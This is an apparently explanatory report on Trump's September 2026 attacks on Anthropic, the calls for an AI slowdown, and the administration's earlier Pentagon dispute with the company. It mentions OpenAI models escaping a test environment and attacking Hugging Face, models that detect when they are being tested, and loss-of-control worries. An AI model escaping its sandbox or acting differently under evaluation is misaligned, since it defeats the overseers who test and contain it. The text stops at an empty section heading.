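# Trump's attacks on Anthropic and the calls for an AI slowdown, September 2026

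## Who was involved and what led up to the attacks

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies and governments to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings while speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In a series of social media posts on 14 September, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and singled out Anthropic, saying his administration had already stopped it from doing harm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Trump and Amodei had dinner together on 27 September.

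### The people and the terms

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and, increasingly, as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Its founders, including Amodei, left its rival OpenAI to start it in 2021, and it has since pitched itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. Amodei has worked on AI for twelve years and expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

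Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is Anthropic's chief competitor. He and Amodei do not get along, but Altman backed the call for a slowdown on the day it appeared. So did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies depend on. He thinks the risks of AI are overblown. On 14 September, Trump phoned him during a podcast interview, and the two agreed about this on air.

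David Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In August he clashed with Amodei over regulation and accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences, *Fortune* reported (Kahn, 2026). He responded to the September appeal by saying that Amodei and Altman should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that they were partly motivated by fear of product-liability suits. Emil Michael is in charge of research and engineering at the US Defense Department, which had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a security risk.

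A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A slowdown, which Amodei calls "pacing", is a deliberate, coordinated reduction in the pace at which companies develop more capable AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) specifies that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. Both of his reasons for wanting this concern loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Trump and his critics both use the word "guardrails", which can mean either legal rules or technical limits on a model, and they do not always make clear which they mean.

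### The week of warnings

Ghaffary and Curran report in *Global capitalism bets it all on AI future, alarming voters* that Anthropic published a blog post in June suggesting that the world might benefit from an AI slowdown. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Semafor reported that Trump, after the OpenAI incident, raised the possibility of further controls on AI, so he was not uniformly hostile at that point.

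On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that it was risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. He said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Few people outside the industry noticed. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

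Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. By his own account, he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text. This work helped to make the models more capable, although some reports call him a safety researcher. His statement accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but raced anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures who used measured language with the press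 expressed the same fear in private. He urged other researchers to consider whether to continue the work.

Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, but never called it fake. He objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to build such systems at all. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race ends up skipping steps. He also described models that recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his evidence about conduct inside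 the company is thin, and he offered mostly testimony about what his colleagues believed.

Coxon's colleagues supported him on that point. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate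 the likelihood of extinction but found the current pace frightening. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his day job had been thinking about how to prevent extinction.

These posts are limited evidence. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure, and people who reply to a viral post to agree with it are a poor sample of a company's staff. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, made roughly this argument in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two labs were thinking, but much less qualified to say whether they were right. Marcus rejected the extinction scenario outright. He also defended Coxon against people, apparently on the political right, who spread false claims about his career and called him a Democratic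 operative without real evidence.

### Why this warning reached the public

More prominent people had given similar warnings before. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike quit OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, who assembled these figures for *Fortune*, concluded that the argument itself had hardly changed, and that the difference lay in its reach and in the political ground on which it landed. (A view on X is one appearance of a post on a screen, so 100 million views is a good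 deal fewer than 100 million readers.)

*Fortune*'s writers offered several explanations over the following week, most often citing the attack on Hugging Face. According to a newsletter (Fortune, 2026), the attack gave the public a concrete case of AI systems doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. People were already uneasy about data centres and jobs. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) also cited people's own experience of using AI agents. Lichtenberg put more emphasis on the response from inside the labs, since current employees had confirmed the account under their own names almost immediately. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) gave a single explanation, that people were finally scared enough to believe a message they had heard before.

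These are journalists' judgements, and nobody has tested them. The comparison with Sharma lends some support to the first. He left the same company and posted on the same platform only seven months earlier, and the summer's hacking incidents happened in between. But that effect is hard to separate from the effect of Hubinger's reply, which alone had drawn about 40 million views by 10 September.

Politicians also responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. No earlier warning had drawn a reaction from both sides of American politics within two days. The political response probably helped keep the story in the news until the weekend,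 when Amodei published his essay, though it cannot explain why the post spread in the first place.

Whether Coxon prompted that essay is uncertain. *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, says he did. Amodei instead cites the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself since the summer. Amodei had also signed the petition in July, so the position was not new to him.

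### The share sale and the elections

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It had filed confidentially in June, when Ghaffary and Curran put its value at $965 billion. By September, Nolan reports, the listing was expected in mid-October at the earliest, and investors might value the company at nearly $2 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, reportedly at a value of more than $1 trillion, until Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, partly for safety reasons.

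With so much money at stake, everyone's motives were suspect. Sceptics have long held that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to seem all-powerful, and Anthropic, weeks away from a share sale, had an obvious interest in seeming powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that his warning was no "marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. The suspicion fits Amodei's proposal less well, since a slowdown could reduce his company's revenue. The sale also required Anthropic to publish a prospectus listing the risks to investors. Nolan suggests that it might have to include the risks to humanity, and a public quarrel with the president would also be awkward to disclose there.

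Trump posted his attacks on 14 September, seven weeks before the 3 November midterm elections for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. By then AI had become a political liability, according to ABC News. Until that month, the political argument over AI had mostly concerned data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Trump's posts treated those complaints and the new calls for a slowdown as a single conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. The prospect of a slower build-out also worried investors, and share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September.

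### Dates, 8 to 27 September 2026

- 8–9 September: Coxon resigned and Hubinger endorsed his warning. OpenAI told reporters on the 8th that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. On the 9th Coxon appeared on CNN.
- 10 September: Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, as PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports.
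- 11 September: Altman told *Fortune*, in an interview that the magazine released the next day, that OpenAI favoured a coordinated slowdown across the industry.
- 12 September: Amodei published his essay. Altman and Musk agreed with him.
- 13 September: Trump rejected a slowdown at Doonbeg, while allowing that AI needed some regulation. He gave no specifics, PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes. Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke against a moratorium.
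- 14 September: Trump posted his attacks. Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.
- 27 September: Trump and Amodei had dinner, their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Goddard (2026), in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, had revealed the plan that day and read it as a sign of thawing relations. Trump confirmed the dinner afterwards and still opposed a slowdown, as Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, reports.

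## What Trump said about Anthropic and about AI risk

Trump had rejected the warnings before Amodei's essay appeared. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he dismissed the fear of extinction outright on 10 September as he left Dallas. The Republican Party held its midterm convention there that week, and Trump met Altman on the sidelines, according to an anonymous source cited by ABC News. Over the following weekend, the heads of three AI companies gave the warning themselves, and Trump responded by attacking one of them by name.

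### The remarks at Doonbeg

On Sunday 13 September, Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort when reporters asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reports. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he added, before complaining that "a lot of negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He did not identify the forces. The Reuters report, which CP24 published as *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), quotes him as saying "very negative forces", and has "could" where the Associated Press has "can".

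The Associated Press was generous in taking this as an acknowledgement that AI needs some regulation. In both agencies' wording, Trump said only that guardrails were possible, not that anyone should put them up, and he immediately turned to the motives of the people asking for them. He also suggested that winning the race would help to deal with the risks.

Other Republicans sounded readier to act that Sunday. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, expected cybersecurity and science policy officials to meet in the coming week to discuss next steps. He thought the president would also want to hear from members of Congress, some of whom were alarmed. Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium but wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", and proposed "one big meeting" with the industry's leaders. He said he had already discussed the matter with Trump.

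### The posts of 14 September

The next day, Trump published six posts about AI on his network, Truth Social, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Most of the phrases that made headlines come from the first post, which Chitwood (2026) quotes at length in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*. Trump opened it by claiming that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said America had "in spades". The day before, he had spoken of guardrails as something the government might add.

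Trump then attacked Anthropic. He wrote that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and promised to keep stopping them. His example was "Dario (Anthropic!)", who he said was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He gave no details in that passage, but the government had clashed with the company twice that year, over the Pentagon's security-risk label and over a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. Both disputes came months before the essay, so Trump was using Anthropic's past to discredit its proposal without discussing the proposal itself.

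Trump also described the government's existing "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies as tremendous. He then wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026) includes the same passage. The supposed conspirators are an odd group, because people who object to a data centre near their town worry about farmland, water and electricity bills, while Amodei and Altman run companies that cannot work without data centres.

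Trump began a later post by asking when anyone in the history of business had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and listed it with the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments. He also called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and made claims about Xi Jinping and Google that are easier to check than the rest.

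In another post, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would be "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all". He said this was wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". Trump added the robots himself; the heads of the three AI companies in the debate had not predicted a robot invasion. Amodei's essay is about software that attacks computer networks and helps to build its own successors.

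The Russia investigation and the impeachments on Trump's list of hoaxes were accusations against him, largely from his political opponents. The list also includes climate change, which is a scientific claim about the world, as is the claim that AI might escape human control, whether or not it is true. The people making the claim about AI in September were also unlikely partisan enemies. CP24 notes that AI executives had supported many of Trump's initiatives in his second term.

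In the remaining posts, Trump called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. In one post he attributed the "outburst" against AI to America's lead over "every other country", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026). There was some basis for the charge of electioneering, since Barack Obama had advised Democrats a few days earlier to campaign on AI, with a plan for safety and for people who lose their jobs. But Ted Cruz, a Republican, had also called the risk frightening, and candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres.

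### Anthropic and everyone else

Only one sentence of what Trump wrote was about Anthropic, though much of the coverage described the day as an attack on the company. In that sentence he accused Amodei of hypocrisy and claimed credit for restraining Anthropic. The rest applied equally to Altman and Musk, who had agreed with Amodei within hours, or to Democrats, or to anyone who had opposed a data centre. His question about bankruptcy, for instance, referred to "the Leaders of an Industry", and OpenAI had as much to lose as Anthropic.

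Still, Amodei is the only AI executive Trump attacked by name in the passages that news organisations quoted. The obvious explanation is that Amodei wrote the essay. The earlier disputes probably also mattered, because they gave Trump an example of a company he had already forced to yield, and he had no comparable story about OpenAI.

Despite the hostility, the two men had dinner thirteen days later. By then Trump had softened towards the other man, or was at least willing to be seen with him, but he had not changed his mind about the policy.

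### The call to Jensen Huang

On the same Monday, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, a conference run by the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. Huang put him on speaker for an audience of technology executives, investors and founders. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told them, and he called the whole thing a hoax (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*).

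He went on to complain that some states were refusing permits for data centres, which in his view make people and states wealthy. He called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and bigger than the internet. He said resistance to it served people who did not want it to happen, and "that could be political people. It could also be China." He was more tentative here than in his posts, where he presented the conspiracy as fact. These quotations come from The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). None of the quoted remarks mentioned Anthropic.

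Huang told Trump that he had seen through the complexities of the issue, and promised that every industry, company and state would win in "the AI race of America". He was more careful when speaking for himself, praising Jacob Coxon's "great courage" and saying organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", and thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. But he also thought a company should slow down or pause if its own people believed it was "out of control". Amodei had said something similar about the whole industry, so the two disagree about whether that condition has been met and whether companies should act individually or together.

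Huang has a financial interest in the question, because Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. It has also gained more from the data-centre boom than any other company. He could still be right that the alarm is overblown, but his opinion is weak evidence for it, just as a company's claims about its own importance are weak evidence when it is about to sell shares.

### Two claims about Xi and Google

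Trump said that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would put no obstacles in AI's path, Stan reports. Trump did not say where or when, but he was most likely referring to the summit of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, in New Delhi on 13 September. Xi promoted AI there, offering to lead a shared community for open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt) and to help other members develop language models and train specialists, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026).

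At the summit that day, Xi also urged countries to speed up the creation of a global system for governing AI, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's report *Си Цзиньпин призвал ускорить создание глобальной системы управления ИИ* (2026). In his speech to the summit's second session, which the state agency Xinhua published as *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), he compared a world without rules to a crossroads without traffic lights, though that passage was about international law in general. In July, he had asked the World AI Conference in Shanghai how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026).

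If Trump meant the New Delhi summit, he was right that China intends to press ahead but wrong that it had renounced all restraint. Beijing did not seem entirely happy either. On the same Sunday, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered China's national security, RTL Today reports. He named Anthropic's Mythos among the systems whose hacking abilities worried him. This does not prove that China would slow down if America did, and governments often ask for global rules that would bind others more than themselves.

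Trump's claim about Google is half right. He wrote that Google wants to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits are too hard to get in the United States, and that he wanted the company "to change their thinking". Google had announced the week before that it would invest €13 billion in Finland, Stan reports, although the money is for data centres at four sites. Trump cited no statement from Google to support his explanation about permits. It is plausible, since many American communities were trying to block data centres at the time. But large technology companies build in many countries at once, so Google may have chosen Finland without giving up a site in the United States.

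If permits did drive Google abroad, it was because of local opposition to data centres, not any AI company's call for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay after Google's announcement.

### The case for Trump's position

Trump's argument is serious, and many people in business and government hold some version of it. They would put it roughly like this.

AI is driving a historic boom in the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants in America, and it has lifted the stock market. A slowdown would immediately sacrifice some of that growth to protect against a disaster whose timing nobody can predict and which many scientists think far-fetched. Those who would lose out include construction workers and towns that had little other prospect of investment.

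America also leads China in AI and could lose that lead. If AI is going to be as powerful as Amodei believes, it matters even more which country has the best AI. Johnson said that losing the edge would threaten national security. Even Coxon told NBC that without international coordination "we risk running the same race with China", which he thought could be equally dangerous. A pause by American companies alone would not solve that problem.

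The government also already has powers it can use. Breaking into computer systems is a crime, whether a person or an AI does it on a company's behalf, and the administration had shown with Anthropic that it was willing to intervene against an AI company. A defender of Trump would say that the government should use its existing powers against actual misconduct before it creates new ones to deal with problems that are only imagined.

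The companies may also have commercial motives. Established firms sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors cannot. Amodei was also asking for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could coordinate on safety. Stanciuc points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company build most of America's frontier models, and competition lawyers will question any request by an industry's leading firms to agree on how fast to release new products. Alarm can also increase sales, as Huang had said of cybersecurity a few days earlier at a Goldman Sachs conference: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem".

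Trump's own version of the last argument, however, weakens his case. He claimed that the regulation would ruin the companies asking for it. If so, they are not asking out of greed, and their request is some evidence that they are sincere. A sceptic about their motives has to argue that the rules would benefit them, which contradicts Trump's claim of "oblivion and bankruptcy". ABC News took Trump's question as a criticism of the executives' business sense. That is a third possibility, but people who have built companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars rarely lack business sense.

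Altman accepted that pacing would require a sacrifice, but wrote that weekend that it would be "well worth this cost". He also told *Fortune* that he would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety first at their expense, and that they had known of this possibility when they invested, Kahn reports. Such statements are easy to make until a company gives up a product or a quarter's revenue, but they show that Altman either did not expect to profit from a slowdown or did not want people to think he did.

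Trump called the danger a hoax and also boasted that he had protected the country from it. The two claims can be reconciled, because he was dismissing a takeover by machines and taking credit for stopping misconduct by people. On this view, AI is a powerful tool that companies may misuse, and the law deals with companies. The position is coherent and common, but it does not address Amodei's main worry, that a company acting lawfully and in good faith could lose control of what it has built.

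Trump's economic and strategic arguments do not depend on AI risk being a "hoax". A person can believe that the boom is valuable, that China must not win and that the labs have selfish motives, and still think that AI could escape human control. Johnson came close to saying this on the Sunday, when he said he wanted both to keep the lead and to have safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". By denying the danger altogether, Trump made a claim that is much harder to defend than the rest of his case.

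### How the press and the markets responded

The Associated Press and *Fortune* both wrote that Trump had lashed out, though at different targets. The Associated Press said he was attacking concerns about rogue AI. Its reporter connected the claim that a smart president is enough of a guardrail with Trump's 2016 boast, "I alone can fix it", and then compared the claim with his record. Trump began his second term by revoking his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than sixteen months later.

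In *Fortune* on 15 September, Kahn wrote about the sudden momentum behind regulation after years in which it had mostly stalled. He described the air as now "electric with possibility" and treated Trump mainly as an obstacle. The headline presented Trump as resisting a slowdown, and the summary beneath described him as angry at Anthropic. This makes the quarrel look more like one between a president and a company than the posts do.

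Writing in Axios, Basu (2026) focused more on Trump's character. *I am the Hoax Buster* argued that he had recast a long and complicated debate in the "partisan grammar" of his movement, with hoaxes, traitors and one man at the centre. Basu thought AI appealed to Trump because it offered him a race that America was winning, huge buildings, executives competing for his attention, a rising stock market and now also experts telling him no. Basu argued that Trump had come to see the boom as his own and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

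This description of how the posts read is persuasive, and it explains why Trump took a policy proposal as an insult. But it is a theory about what Trump was thinking, which is harder to check than the Associated Press's dates. Basu also claims that Trump had been for acceleration "from the start", which is too simple. As recently as July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump had raised the possibility of more controls.

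American technology shares slumped on Monday, the first day of trading since Amodei's essay, because investors feared that companies would cut their spending. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, fell 3.4 percent. Building data centres more slowly would mean fewer orders for advanced chips and construction materials.

The reports attribute the fall to the calls for a slowdown, not to Trump's reply. Such explanations are guesses about many people's motives, but the timing fits this one. Trump had spent the day promising that the government would not hold AI back, which evidently did not reassure shareholders enough to undo the losses. They may have reasoned that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without asking him.

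## The administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic

Trump administration officials had been quarrelling with Anthropic for eleven months when Trump wrote in September that his administration had stopped "Dario" from doing harm. The quarrel began with an argument on social media about state laws. By the following summer, the government had tried to drive the company out of military work and had briefly made its best models unavailable to everyone.

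### The charge of "woke AI"

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a post on X of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening politicians into writing rules that would suit Anthropic and burden smaller firms. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of what the industry was building. Days later, Sacks said Anthropic also wanted to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

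The phrase put Anthropic's government sales at risk, because in July 2025 Trump had signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only AI models free of what he considered ideological bias. But Sacks was mainly complaining about state regulation of AI, which the administration wanted Congress to stop. Amodei had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic later supported a California act that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

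Amodei published his reply on Anthropic's website on 21 October. He listed matters on which the company and the administration agreed, including the military's use of Claude. He pointed out that the strictest parts of California's act exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so it could hardly destroy start-ups. He answered the charge of bias by citing outside studies that had found Claude no more slanted than its rivals. His point about start-ups is good, but it does not settle whether Anthropic benefits from rules that it already follows and a large competitor might not. The studies are less relevant, since Sacks was complaining more about legislation than about Claude's answers.

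No government action against the company followed. Neither man gave way, and the Pentagon went on using Claude.

### The two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Most of what is publicly known about the Pentagon dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling begins with facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public's. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but still not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal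 autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no person deciding.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts, and from then on Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

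Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. On weapons, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he objected partly to the law itself. Much information about Americans can be collected legally because, until recently, nobody could sift through all of it, and Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law would therefore offer less protection than it seemed to. The company also feared that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

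The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say in the matter, because Congress decides what surveillance and weapons are lawful and commanders answer to an elected president, while Anthropic's managers answer to neither. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer fighting a war would have to know the contract for each piece of software before using it. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that officials also thought the limits unnecessary, since laws and military policies already covered both uses. OpenAI and Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

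Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave two examples of how this could go wrong. The first was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, an arrangement few commanders would accept. The second was the January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of a later appeal ruling, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified this as the Maduro operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him seriously doubt that Anthropic would leave its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had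 told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use before the Pentagon took any action.

There was also a technical worry that a company with strong moral views could in principle train its next model to refuse orders the company disliked. A model's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody can check it by reading the code, as they might with ordinary software. Lawfare, a website about national security law, accepted that from the government's perspective Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

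These are good reasons for a defence department to buy its AI elsewhere, and Anthropic never denied that the department could do so. The company's limits were also only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. The lawsuits were about the penalties that the government imposed instead of changing supplier.

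### The ultimatum, the ban and the label

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from the whole government and declare it a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's formal label for a supplier it considers a security danger. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The second threat implied that the government needed the company that the first would ban. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

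At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if Anthropic did not help during that time.

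A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. He also wrote that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which went much further than the label required. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts.

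Agencies began to comply the same day. The State Department told its staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury followed on Monday. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

Reports give different dates for the designation because it happened in several steps. Hegseth announced it in a post on 27 February, made the formal determination on 3 March and informed Anthropic in a letter that arrived on 4 March. Reports that give February use the date of the post. *Fortune* puts the designation in April, probably because an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend it.

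Michael wrote the case for the label in a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The memo described Anthropic as "hostile" and as an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief, and the company has had more success against one designation than the other. Congress passed what is now section 3252 after worrying in 2010 that a globalised electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain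 Security Act of 2018 is broader, because it covers "any person" and also includes the word "manipulate". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under the 2018 act, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there over that act and in California over section 3252 and Trump's ban.

In California, Lin suspended the ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She delayed her order for a week, and its effect was unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it left the other designation untouched, in which case Anthropic was in much the same position as before. He said one could also read the order as covering both designations.

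The Justice Department had meanwhile retreated from Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software that would end up in a national security system. If so, the label restricted contractors far less than Hegseth had announced, though those who had seen only his post would not have known.

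A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The United States was then fighting Iran. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the judges had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

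#### The California ruling of 27 August

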